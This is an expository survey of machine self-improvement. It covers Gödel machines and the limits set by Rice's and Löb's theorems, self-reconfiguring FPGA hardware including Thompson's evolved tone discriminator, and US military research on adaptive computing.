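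Each technique has a starting probability P, which is higher for shorter programs. In phase i of the search, every technique with P of at least 1/2ⁱ runs for up to 2ⁱ × P steps. If the language has two instructions, a technique ten instructions long has a probability of 1/1,024, so it gets one step in phase 10 and 1,024 steps in phase 20. This schedule finds a proof in at most a fixed multiple of the time the best technique would need alone, but the multiple grows with 1/P. For a technique 100 instructions long, 1/P is about 10³⁰. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can rewrite the searcher to make it faster, but the original searcher must first find a proof that such a rewrite is worthwhile.

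### What the machine must prove before a rewrite

A candidate rewrite is a program called switchprog. Before running it, the machine must prove a statement of this form:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The machine runs switchprog if switchbit is 1 at time t₁, and otherwise continues with its present program. The statement therefore means that switching at t₁ gives a higher expected utility than not switching. Once the searcher has a proof, the machine checks that t₁ is still in the future, sets the bit and hands control to switchprog at t₁. Switchprog may then replace any of the software, including the searcher, the axioms and the utility function. The machine can adopt a new utility function only if it has proved that doing so is better according to the old one, so it cannot switch to a goal merely because it is easier to reach.

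The proof does not have to calculate either utility exactly. It may be easy to prove that a rewrite is worthwhile if it would double the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and take almost no time to install. Schmidhuber also imagines a machine whose best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly, but whose initial problem solver begins with a very long set-up phase. A short proof could show that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing.

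Schmidhuber calls a proved rewrite globally optimal because the right-hand side of the inequality, the utility of not switching, already accounts for any better rewrite that the search would find later. Keeping the present program means continuing the search. Suppose rewrite A would add 10 to the expected reward, but further search would soon find rewrite B, which adds 50 and cannot be combined with A. The inequality for A is then false, so a machine with sound axioms cannot prove it and will wait for B.

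This claim compares the rewrite only with those that this particular searcher would find in the time available, so a far better program could still exist. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they do not lead to a contradiction, but they must be true as well to guarantee that a proved improvement is real. For example, a robot's axioms might consistently state that a rotten floor is solid. The robot could then prove that a new route across it is better, adopt the route and fall through.

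### Rice's theorem and the shortage of proofs

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no general method can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Performing at least as well as a given standard is such a property.

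No method can correctly judge the performance of every program, because it could also solve the halting problem, which Turing showed in 1936 to have no general solution. Given any program Q, one can write a new program that first runs Q and then behaves exactly like a program known to perform well. The new program performs well if Q eventually stops, but never gets to the task if Q runs forever. Judging its performance correctly would therefore reveal whether Q stops.

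Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but proofs about particular programs are still possible, and programmers often write them. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine handles a limited number of events in its limited lifetime. If a Gödel machine cannot determine whether a rewrite is useful, it ignores the rewrite.

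The larger problem is that a Gödel machine would have to ignore many changes because it couldn't prove them useful. People adopt changes without proof all the time, contrary to Schmidhuber's argument that humans can't do much with a rewrite that has no proof of usefulness either. An engineer who sees a new version of a program win 900 of 1,000 trials will usually install it. A Gödel machine could record the same trials, but it would still have to prove from its environment axioms that they are a good guide to future reward.

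The proof then depends on the prior, the probabilities that the axioms assign to possible worlds before any observation. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that these probabilities are arbitrary, so a logical proof about the environment is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. The objection is weaker for changes inside the computer. A proof that a new sorting routine returns the same results in fewer steps depends on the hardware axioms, which engineers can check much more thoroughly than assumptions about the world. A better theorem prover would find more proofs of either kind but would not correct mistaken assumptions.

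### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a proof system cannot, in general, vouch for itself. Let T be a system of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic, and let φ be any statement. T trusts itself about φ if it can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem states that whenever T can prove this, it can also prove φ. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a system can trust itself only "when it already knows the answer". The argument has four steps:

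1. Using a technique of Gödel's, write a statement S that T can prove equivalent to "if T proves S, then φ".
2. If T proves S, it can also prove that it has done so, and the two together give a proof of φ. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves φ".
3. T trusts itself about φ, so it can shorten this to "if T proves S, then φ". That is equivalent to S, so T has proved S.
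4. T can now also prove "T proves S", and φ follows.

If φ is "0 = 1", a system that trusts itself about φ can prove that 0 = 1, which makes it useless.

In 2013 the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for machines that build their own successors. They considered a machine that acts only when it can prove that the action will achieve its goal. The machine must decide whether to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. The successor is supposed to be cleverer, so the machine cannot predict its actions. It knows only that the successor will have proved that each one will achieve the goal.

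To approve the successor, the machine has to infer "this action achieves the goal" from "the successor has proved that this action achieves the goal". By Löb's theorem, it can do so only for actions that it can already prove will succeed, so it would have to do the successor's work in advance. It could approve a successor with suitably weaker axioms, but if every generation did the same, their reasoning would get weaker each time.

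A Gödel machine has a similar problem. Later rewrites might do harm, but Schmidhuber argues that the first proof already takes them into account. However, the machine cannot yet identify those rewrites. It can establish only that its searcher, or the new one, will have proved them useful, and it cannot in general conclude from this that they will be. Rewrites that only speed up the machine's decisions, without changing them, may avoid the problem because the machine can compare the two versions step by step. The problem is most serious for a new searcher that would find proofs the old one could not predict.

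### Ways round Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described two endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of reasoning strength. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes letting the successor think but not act. The original agent then only has to decide whether to accept the successor's judgement about a particular action, which is an easier problem. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean preventing it from changing some of its code, so it would be unable to improve that code even if it turned out to be poor.

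Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form statements about their own reasoning. Löb's argument needs three rules: an agent that knows "if A then B" and knows A also knows B; an agent that knows something knows that it knows it; and an agent knows whatever its logic can prove. The paper offers two logics that avoid the contradiction. Any such logic must drop an assumption that the standard ones make, so its agents cannot reach some conclusions that agents in the standard logics can.

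Löb's theorem applies to proof, so an agent that reasons with probabilities may avoid it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) looked for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would not want to modify itself. An agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its success depends only on how it behaves and not on how it is built. They found this unsatisfying because a realistic agent can't plan its whole life in a single calculation.

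An agent that chooses one action at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it believes there is an 80 per cent chance that it picks red on the other occasion, red has an expected value of $4 and green $2, so it picks red and misses the $10.

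To rule out such cases, Demski and colleagues had to assume that the agent's separate choices already fit together. They call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good, and they went on to look for weaker assumptions. Their results also concern whether an agent would leave itself unchanged, and do not give it a way to recognise a better version of itself.

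*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a system that estimates quantities from arguments weaker than proofs. Löb's theorem does not seem to stop such a system from trusting itself, but the paper adds that nobody can really investigate this without a clearer idea of how the system would work.

### How much must a system know about itself?

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Zhang, Yuan and Zhang tried to state what a system must know about itself to keep improving without outside help. They started from von Neumann's theory of machines that build other machines. Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. To copy itself, a machine needed both a description of itself and the parts to carry out that description.

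Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for self-improvement, which they call introspection. Their model is a program that obtains its own source code, simulates it for at most T steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified version. A 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist. For any computable procedure f that turns programs into programs, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does, so a program can act on its own text.

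The paper's formal results support less than its conclusions suggest. One theorem states that an introspective program can eventually turn itself into any program, but this does not show that the system can improve. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change and a modifier that counts through all possible strings until it reaches the right one. Reaching a particular string of 1,000 binary digits would take about 10³⁰¹ changes. Given enough time, Friedberg's Learner could also have reached any of Herman's possible programs.

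Another theorem is that any system able to make every possible change to itself must contain a complete description of itself. The proof assumes that nothing outside the system supplies its code, and it treats an edit as writing out the whole program again. But a program on an ordinary computer can read its own code in memory and change one part of it. The EDSAC loop altered a single order without any description of the rest. The paper's reply is that a system is not autonomous if it gets its code from its environment, for example through a special hardware instruction. But if reading memory counts as outside help, hardly any real program is autonomous. Even the Gödel machine's proof techniques can read any part of the machine's memory.

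Zhang and colleagues also prove that their program is equivalent to a Gödel machine and makes globally optimal changes if its evaluator is replaced with a checker for Schmidhuber's target statement, its modifier is replaced with his proof searcher, and his axioms and utility function are added. A Gödel machine can therefore take the form of an introspective program, but the guarantee doesn't extend to introspective programs with other evaluators. Elsewhere they write that an introspective self-improver "inevitably forfeits global optimality" because it judges changes by simulations of limited length. The two statements can both be true only if they describe different versions of the program, and anything built from an LLM is closer to the version without the guarantee.

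The paper is more useful on what existing systems can inspect. An LLM agent can read its scaffold as text, but the LLM has far too many weights to read in the same way. Evidence is mixed on whether models have some other source of information about their own behaviour. The paper cites a study in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, and a study of 21 models that found no such advantage.

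A system that cannot predict the effect of a change can still make the change, run the new version and see whether it does better, as present-day agents do with benchmark tests. It can therefore improve without a complete model of itself, but it has to spend time and computation on a trial of each change, and it learns only about the cases it has tried.

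## Can a machine rewire its own hardware?

A computer can rewire part of its own hardware if that part is a reconfigurable chip called a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). It can switch by itself between circuits that engineers designed beforehand. It can also search for new circuits once someone has given it a test for judging them, but such searches have found only small circuits. It cannot make itself a new chip, because that takes a factory and people to run it.

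### How an FPGA works

An FPGA is a grid of small logic cells connected by wires. In most FPGAs, each cell contains a lookup table. A table with two inputs has four entries, one for each input combination (00, 01, 10 and 11), and the cell outputs the matching entry. The entries 0, 0, 0, 1 make it compute AND, and 0, 1, 1, 1 make it compute OR. Changing the last 1 of the OR table to 0 gives "exclusive or", which is 1 only when the inputs differ. A table with four inputs, a common size, has 16 entries and can compute any of 65,536 functions.

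Electronic switches determine which wires feed which cells. A memory on the chip holds the setting of every switch and the entries of every table, so a program that writes to this memory changes the circuit. The wires themselves are fixed at the factory, and the configuration only changes which of them are connected.

The settings come from a configuration file, or bitstream. *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs* (Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan, 2022) uses a cheap chip with 7,680 lookup tables and a bitstream of about 135 kilobytes, or 1.08 million bits. The tables account for only about 123,000 of those bits, and most of the rest set the wiring.

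That chip clears its whole configuration memory before it loads a new file, which interrupts its work. Many larger FPGAs also accept a partial file, which contains little more than some addresses in the configuration memory, the new settings for them and a checksum. According to AMD's *Downloading a Partial BIT File* (2025), the rest of the chip keeps running while the file loads. Engineers have to divide the design in advance into a static region and one or more regions that can change. AMD-Xilinx's *Dynamic Function eXchange (DFX)* describes an example with two changeable regions and four alternative circuits for each. The static region does not change during this process, so a machine that reconfigures itself this way always has some circuits it cannot alter.

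### Estrin's fixed plus variable computer

Gerald Estrin, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent the summer of 1959 working on a challenge from his colleague John Pasta to extend what digital computers could do. He recalled in *Reconfigurable Computer Origins* that he presented his first results in May 1960, in a paper on "the fixed plus variable structure computer". The fixed part was an ordinary general-purpose computer. The variable part was a set of building blocks that could be rearranged into special circuits for each problem.

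Estrin wanted to make computers faster. In his abstract, quoted in EEJournal's *Crossing the Reconfigurable Computing Chasm*, he mentioned important problems that existing machines could not practicably compute, and large computers then in development that were meant to be ten or a hundred times faster. A circuit built for one calculation can do many of its steps at once, whereas a general-purpose computer has to fetch and carry out instructions.

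*Supporting Dynamic Control-Flow Execution for Runtime Reconfigurable Processors* (2026) describes a modern version, in which a conventional processor sits beside a reconfigurable area with several slots. The processor loads a special-purpose circuit into a slot when a program needs it and replaces it when the program needs a different one.

### Switching between circuits that people designed

In *PD-Swap*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used partial reconfiguration to run a small LLM on an FPGA. An LLM first processes the whole prompt, which takes a great deal of arithmetic. It then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, at a speed that depends mainly on how fast it can fetch data from memory. These two phases suit different circuits for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. Keeping both circuits on the chip at once would take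 the design to 106 per cent of the available lookup tables. Loading them in turn into the same region reduces this to 87 per cent.

A swap takes about 45 milliseconds. The chip starts it as soon as the reading circuit has finished its last job, while other circuits are still processing the prompt. For a 128-token prompt, about 31 milliseconds of the swap therefore add no delay. PD-Swap generated text 1.11 times as fast as a fixed design on the same type of chip when there were 64 tokens of earlier text, and 2.02 times as fast when there were 2,048.

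The machine switches between the two circuits without help, many times a day if necessary, but people designed both circuits, produced both files in advance and fixed the rule for switching. A system can also learn the rule, though this doesn't give it any new circuits to choose from. *Reinforcement learning for hardware acceleration and system-level optimization* (2026) surveys systems that learn from reward which configuration suits the current workload, and names unstable training and the time lost to reconfiguration as practical limits.

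### Thompson's tone discriminator

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search to configure an FPGA directly. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, with a steady output of 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, notes that the task would be trivial with a clock to time the input. He provided neither a clock nor any components outside the chip, and many people thought it could not be done. Each cell passed a signal on within about five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the lower tone lasted a millisecond, some 200,000 times longer.

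The chip, a Xilinx XC6216, had 4,096 cells in a square, and Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner. Each cell could connect to its four neighbours and compute any function of two inputs. Each cell took 18 bits to configure, so all 100 took 1,800, which allows about 7 × 10⁵⁴¹ configurations. The XC6216 suited the search because no configuration could damage it.

An ordinary desktop computer ran the search, starting with 50 random strings of 1,800 digits. It loaded each string onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage during each burst. The score was essentially the difference between the average for one tone and the average for the other. The computer copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by combining parts of good strings and randomly changing an average of 2.7 digits in each.

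In earlier experiments Thompson had scored circuits only on whether the output was above or below the level that counts as a logical 1, and the search failed. Measuring the voltage instead let him give credit for very small improvements. He also had to adjust the scoring formula so that a circuit that merely connected its input to its output would score zero. Without this adjustment, a slight effect of frequency on the measuring equipment gave these useless circuits a small advantage, and the search got stuck on them.

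| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | A constant 5 volts, whatever the tone |
| 220 | More or less a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost steady at 5 volts for 1 kHz, still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct except for infrequent spikes |
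| 4,100 | Correct, with no visible spikes |

Thompson stopped after 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 tests. The experiment took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent playing tones.

He then tried to find out which cells the final circuit needed. He traced the wires and found that about half of the connected cells and wires had no path to the output. He also held cells at a constant 0 or 1, one after another, and left each one that way if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit got worse when he held them constant. Holding one of them constant degraded the circuit severely, although that cell's result was not sent anywhere. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

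The circuit was made of logic gates but did not use them for logic. A gate is a small group of transistors, which designers operate at two extreme voltages that stand for 0 and 1. The search was not restricted to those extremes, and circuits from partway through it produced voltages in between that would look absurd to a digital designer. Thompson argued that people have to divide a circuit into parts with limited interactions to understand it, but that a search can work without these divisions because it tests real hardware. He thought the result took up much less silicon than a human design would, though he conceded that "such assertions are always open to attack from genius designers".

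### One chip at one temperature

A circuit that relies on physical details may stop working when those details change. During the search, the chip's case was at about 31°C, give or take five degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. The output was no longer steady at 43°C, with a 60-watt light bulb beside the chip, or at 23.5°C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening.

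Thompson moved the final population to another 10-by-10 area of the same chip, but did not try a second chip in this experiment. In the new area, the best circuit's score dropped by about 7 per cent, while another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, performance was perfect again.

Moving an evolved circuit to another chip can cause much worse problems. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved a circuit to produce pulses at a set frequency and copied it to three other chips of the same model. It did not work on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output failed. Even a simple hand-designed oscillator varied between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz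 across four chips. Conventional digital circuits avoid such problems by using a clock and leaving a margin for differences in speed.

As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that tolerated these differences would score well. Sensitivity to the individual chip can also be useful. Whitley and colleagues mention a 2006 project that used a genetic algorithm to adjust the clock timing of finished chips to correct each chip's flaws.

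In Thompson's experiment, a separate computer ran the search, so the FPGA did not rewire itself. But IEEE's *Self Evolution* describes a system contained entirely on one FPGA that generates and tests its own image-processing circuits and adapts them to its input without human intervention. The system's designers still had to define what counts as a good image, and a better image filter does not help the search find the next one.

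### An antenna for three satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission used an evolved design, although it was for an antenna rather than a circuit. The mission's three small satellites needed antennas for the X-band, a range of microwave frequencies. Hornby, Lohn and Linden used two evolutionary programs to design them. One evolved instructions for constructing an antenna, arranged in a tree rather like Koza's programs, and the other evolved a list of numbers that described the antenna's shape. Engineers built and tested the best antenna from each program, and both outperformed the mission contractor's hand-designed antenna.

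Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2005) explain in *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna* that the mission then changed its launch vehicle, which put the satellites into a much lower orbit and altered what the antennas had to do. According to NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the team made minimal changes to the programs, mostly to the scoring, and evolved new designs. The satellites launched with evolved antennas on 22 March 2006.

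People set the requirements, revised how designs were scored when the orbit changed, and made and tested the antennas. The search supplied only the shape, and it could not alter that shape after launch. Similarly, AI systems help to design new chips, but a factory has to make them, and the computer that ran the design software keeps its old circuits until someone installs the new ones.

### Why evolved circuits stayed small

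Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series soon after Thompson's experiment. Its configuration format had been public, but later manufacturers kept theirs secret and encrypted the files, partly for security. Whitley and colleagues blame this for halting research like Thompson's for nearly two decades. They acknowledge that others in the field consider slow tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits more important.

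Recent work supports both explanations. After hobbyists worked out the format of a newer chip, the Lattice iCE40, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported evolving a tone discriminator on it, with over 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier attempts. Access to the format clearly mattered, but the task was still Thompson's from 1996, and the search space on a modern chip is larger. Whitley and colleagues used 96 blocks with 864 configuration digits each, nearly 83,000 in total, and had to forbid most of the possible connections to make the search possible.

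Faster loading helps much only if each test is short. Fritzsch and colleagues calculated that their smaller files would save more than 11 hours in an experiment with 250,000 reconfigurations. Thompson's experiment had about as many reconfigurations, but each test took five seconds, so the saving would have been a small part of the total time.

As a circuit grows, tests also cover less of what it can do. A computer can easily check an adder on all 4,096 pairs of six-digit binary numbers, but 32-digit binary numbers form about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs. Engineers can instead prove that a conventional logic circuit works, but a proof about Thompson's circuit would have to account for the physics of that piece of silicon.

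Engineers normally describe a circuit in a programming language instead of writing the configuration digits directly. Software then translates the description into logic cells, places each cell on the chip and finds wires to connect them. This can take hours for a large circuit, which is far too slow for a search that needs thousands of candidates. Salvador, Otero and colleagues (2011) prepared a library of components, each with its own partial configuration file, so that an evolutionary search could combine them without repeating the translation, but the search could use only those components.

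*VPR-Evolve* (2026) uses several LLM agents to modify the translation software. The agents plan, write and review changes to the algorithms that place and connect the cells, adapting them to a particular circuit. The system was tested on five circuits of 37,000 to 167,000 basic elements, each far larger than Thompson's. Every trial still requires a complete run of the software, which takes more computation for larger circuits. Better translation software would help with later circuits too, but it would not improve the agents that rewrote it.

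An FPGA has a fixed number of cells and wires, and loading a new file cannot add more. PD-Swap gets more out of its chip by using the same cells for different circuits at different times. *RISC-V and machine learning* (2026) estimates that full FPGA-style reconfiguration doubles a processor's area and takes milliseconds to seconds. It instead proposes processors that can change only a few settings chosen by their designers. This would add 2 to 5 per cent to the area, and each change would take nanoseconds.

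### Circuits that repair themselves

Much of the work on self-reconfiguring hardware in 2026 aims at repair. Radiation can flip bits in an FPGA's memory, and nobody can replace a chip on a distant spacecraft. The usual protection is to build two or three copies of a circuit and compare their outputs.

*Emulated Integrity Replica* (Malik, Suvizi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the extra copies of the circuit with software on a processor on the same chip. A fast program recalculates selected results and compares them with the circuit's output. If they differ, a slower program imitates the circuit gate by gate, starting from the last good saved state, to work out what the present state should be. The system then writes that state back to the FPGA. In tests with neural networks, the system detected at least 95 per cent of faults while checking the 30 per cent of neurons that mattered most. A second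 copy of the circuit would have raised average power use from 2.98 to 5.79 watts. The system only restores a known good state, so it cannot deal with permanent damage, which would require a different circuit.

In *Self-Organising Digital Circuits*, Barylli, Béna and colleagues (2026) let the system look for a different circuit. They simulated a network of 240 gates, each with a four-input lookup table. Every gate uses the same small neural network, which repeatedly adjusts the gate's table using information from the gates wired to it. The researchers trained this neural network beforehand on many circuits, so the repair needs no new evolutionary search.

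The system was much better at repairing circuits than at building them. Starting from a working adder, it recovered more than 99.99 per cent of output digits after reversible damage, even when the damage was up to five times as extensive as in training. The repaired circuit usually had a new set of tables that did the same job as the old one. In a test that permanently disabled a tenth of the gates, accuracy recovered to about 97 per cent. When building circuits from scratch, the system got 96 per cent of the digits right in addition and 84 per cent in multiplication, too few for the circuits to be useful for arithmetic.

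These circuits have hundreds of gates, whereas commercial FPGAs have thousands to millions of lookup tables, and Barylli and colleagues reported no trial on a physical chip. The system changes only the tables, and the researchers describe enabling it to add, remove and reroute connections as the main unsolved problem. The neural network that makes the repairs keeps the weights it had at the end of training, so it does not get better at repairs with experience.

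## What did the armed forces want from adaptive computers, and what did they get?

The American armed forces wanted computers that could learn to recognise images, rearrange their own circuits during a calculation, and detect and correct their own failures. The research they paid for produced smaller and much faster signal processors, as well as software that could monitor itself. In most cases the machine could adjust weights or choose from a list of designs, but engineers had supplied the designs and the rules for choosing.

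### The Navy's perceptron

In July 1957 the Office of Naval Research began supporting a project at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, where the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was designing a machine called the perceptron. Rosenblatt (1958) announced a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". He expected it to distinguish letters, human profiles and types of aircraft, and in the more distant future he imagined perceptrons in automatic pilots, landing systems and robot space explorers. In July 1958 The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine eventually to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. In his own article, however, Rosenblatt ruled out practical applications in the immediate future, partly because the basic units cost far too much.

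The finished machine, the Mark I, filled a room. It had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units, according to Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). Fixed wires connected the sensors to the association units, largely at random. An association unit switched on when the signals reaching it added up to a set threshold, and then sent a signal to the response units through adjustable weights. Electric motors turned variable resistors to change these weights.

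In 1960 Rosenblatt published a rule for setting them:

new weight = old weight + η × (t − o) × v

Here t is the right answer (1 or 0), o is the machine's answer, v is 1 if the association unit is on and 0 if it is off, and η is the size of the step. Suppose a response unit switches on when its total reaches 1, and a picture of a square activates three association units whose weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The total is 0.9, so the machine answers 0. If the right answer is 1 and η is 0.1, each of the three weights rises by 0.1. The total becomes 1.2, so the machine now correctly answers 1 for this square.

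Rosenblatt proved that if any setting of the weights sorts all the training pictures correctly, the rule will find one in a finite number of steps. But someone had to supply the right answer for every picture, so a person was still the evaluator. Without this help, his original design tended to end up giving the same answer to everything. He expected a version with gradually fading weights to form its own categories, but the rule that drew other researchers into the field needed a teacher.

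The perceptron could not change its random wiring or its number of units, which limited how much it could gain from training. Rosenblatt calculated the performance of a perceptron with 100 association units for each of two answers, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles. It would be right 92 per cent of the time on pictures it had already seen and 85 per cent of the time on new ones. With unlimited training, both figures would approach 88.7 per cent. Its builders would have to add association units to do better.

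The Office of Naval Research also sponsored work with no stated military purpose. In November 1963 it held a symposium on self-organizing systems at the California Institute of Technology. Engineers from Northrop, Ford and other companies led some of the sessions. The foreword to Garvey (1963), *Self-Organizing Systems, 1963*, gives the aim as critical discussion of "relatively uncommon approaches" at an early stage, and mentions no naval task. One paper dealt with learning networks of several layers and another with detecting signals of unknown form. E. R. Lewis of General Precision had built an electronic model of a nerve cell because physiologists had found real neurons to be much more complicated than on-off switches. He argued that nobody could judge what a single neuron could compute without taking this complexity into account. The sponsors and researchers were laying the groundwork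 for a new discipline and left its possible naval uses for later.

### Software that could "reach through" to the hardware

DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, made more specific requests in its 1997 call for proposals, *Adaptive Computing Systems*. The agency asked for software that could "reach through" to a layer of reconfigurable hardware and optimise it directly. A key goal was to make these changes while a program was running.

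For example, a machine might build circuits with only as much precision as the current stage of a calculation needs. Multiplying two 16-digit binary numbers involves 256 one-digit products, while multiplying two 8-digit numbers involves only 64. A simple circuit for the shorter numbers therefore takes about a quarter of the space, and the machine could use the space saved for something else.

DARPA wanted adaptive computers for many uses, including target recognition, mission planning and synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into a detailed image. It also wanted satellites and unmanned aircraft to detect a damaged part of a chip and keep working without it. It excluded research that would mainly produce "evolutionary improvement".

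One project it funded, SLAAC (System Level Applications of Adaptive Computing), tested FPGAs on six military problems. FPGAs are the rewirable chips that Thompson used in his evolution experiment. Schott, Bellows and colleagues report the results in *Applications of Adaptive Computing Systems for Signal Processing Challenges*.

| Problem | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising targets in radar images from Joint STARS surveillance aircraft | 2 million pixels per second | 1.09 million, with an estimated 2.5 million on a newer host computer |
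| Processing sonar signals to track submarines | Faster processing | 42 times as fast as conventional processors |
| Analysing jamming of the Navy's Aegis radar | The same functions in less space | One board replaced a cabinet of 35 modules, a 95 per cent reduction in volume |
| Receiving wide-band radio signals | 100 million samples per second | Aim achieved |
| Recognising features in images with many colour bands | Faster processing of large images | About 100 times faster after training |
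| Recognising targets at night from M1 tanks | Ten 180-degree views per second | The most demanding stage ran fast enough |

The sonar result was a surprise because most engineers thought sonar needed more complicated arithmetic than FPGAs could handle. The tank problem came from the Night Vision Laboratories. Their algorithm had six stages, and the first took 90 per cent of the computation. The equipment had to fit into two slots of a standard rack. The designers put an FPGA board in one for the first stage and an ordinary processor board in the other for the remaining five. They built all the first-stage templates, the patterns the system looked for, into a single circuit. This made it fast, but engineers would have to compile another circuit if the Army wanted to look for something new.

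The radar work came closer to DARPA's original idea. Sandia National Laboratories wanted to change its image-processing scripts without a hardware designer, so the SLAAC team wrote a compiler that turned a script into custom circuits in seconds. A person still wrote the script and decided when to change it. For colour images, the team used evolvable hardware, which left more of the design to a search, but people still chose the task and trained the system.

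SLAAC had more trouble with changing circuits during a calculation. Its second-generation board, SLAAC-1V, used a fifth of one FPGA for permanent circuits that communicated with the host computer. The designers hoped to keep these running while the board replaced the application circuits on the rest of the chip. The board could reprogram all its chips in about 15 milliseconds, but the design software never became able to merge two independently prepared configurations on one chip. On the next board, Osiris, the designers moved the permanent circuits to a separate chip. None of the six problems involved recovering from damage, an ability DARPA had wanted for satellites.

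A smaller DARPA project put reconfigurable hardware next to the sensor. *Development of an Adaptive Computing System with Remote Pods for Data Acquisition* (Pirger, 2000) describes a controller that Pirger's company installed in a Cornell University instrument for infrared astronomy. It replaced an expensive and inflexible controller, and ran a detector of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and six motors that moved the filters and optics. Pirger suggested that a military version could switch in milliseconds from searching a wide area to tracking a single target. He also noted that most reconfigurable systems still required programming at the level of hardware design, which excluded nearly all software programmers.

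### Programs that judge their own behaviour

In December 1997 DARPA issued a separate call for self-adaptive software, which it defined as software that "evaluates its own behavior and changes behavior" if it is failing at its task or could do better. Laddaga quotes this definition in *Active Software* and explains that such a program would have to contain some of its programmers' knowledge, because it would correct and retest itself while running. Programmers normally do this work offline.

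The software DARPA wanted would need a description of its goals to tell success from failure. It would need a model of its own structure, showing what each component does, to trace a failure to a particular part, and alternative components for each major function, with descriptions of when each is suitable. DARPA also wanted the software to generate some of the code connecting these components. The program could then treat its work as a plan and revise the plan when a step failed, or regulate itself much as a control system regulates a factory.

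Suppose a program has two ways of finding vehicles in a picture, a fast one and a more thorough one. If the thorough method misses its deadline, the program can measure the delay and switch to the fast one. But if the fast method mistakes a lorry for a tank, the program may have no way of finding out. Laddaga considered evaluation the hardest and most important problem, particularly when the right answer isn't available for comparison. He suggested the software might then have to estimate how likely it was to be right. The checks also take computing time, most of which seems wasted because the software usually works as expected.

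### DASADA

DARPA's DASADA programme (Dynamic Assembly for Systems Adaptability, Dependability and Assurance) tried to make large military systems adaptable. Developers would insert probes into a running system to collect data, and gauges would turn the data into measures such as how long a service took to respond. Other software would compare these measures with a model of the system, find the cause of a problem, and replace or reconnect components without shutting the system down. John Salasin of DARPA hoped that one component could compensate for the failure of another, making the system "self-healing" in theory, according to GCN's *DARPA prescribes funds for self-healing systems R&D* (2001).

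In June 2001 the programme's 19 project teams showed their work in Baltimore. Mandak and Stowell (2001), two officers studying at the Naval Postgraduate School, assessed the projects in their master's thesis, *Dynamic Assembly for System Adaptability, Dependability and Assurance (DASADA) Project Analysis*. They recommended that DARPA consider six projects for further funding and thought that three others showed great promise but needed testing in a real application. They criticised some of the others, and called one demonstration, a simulated lift without a working scheduling algorithm, "a complete waste of time and energy".

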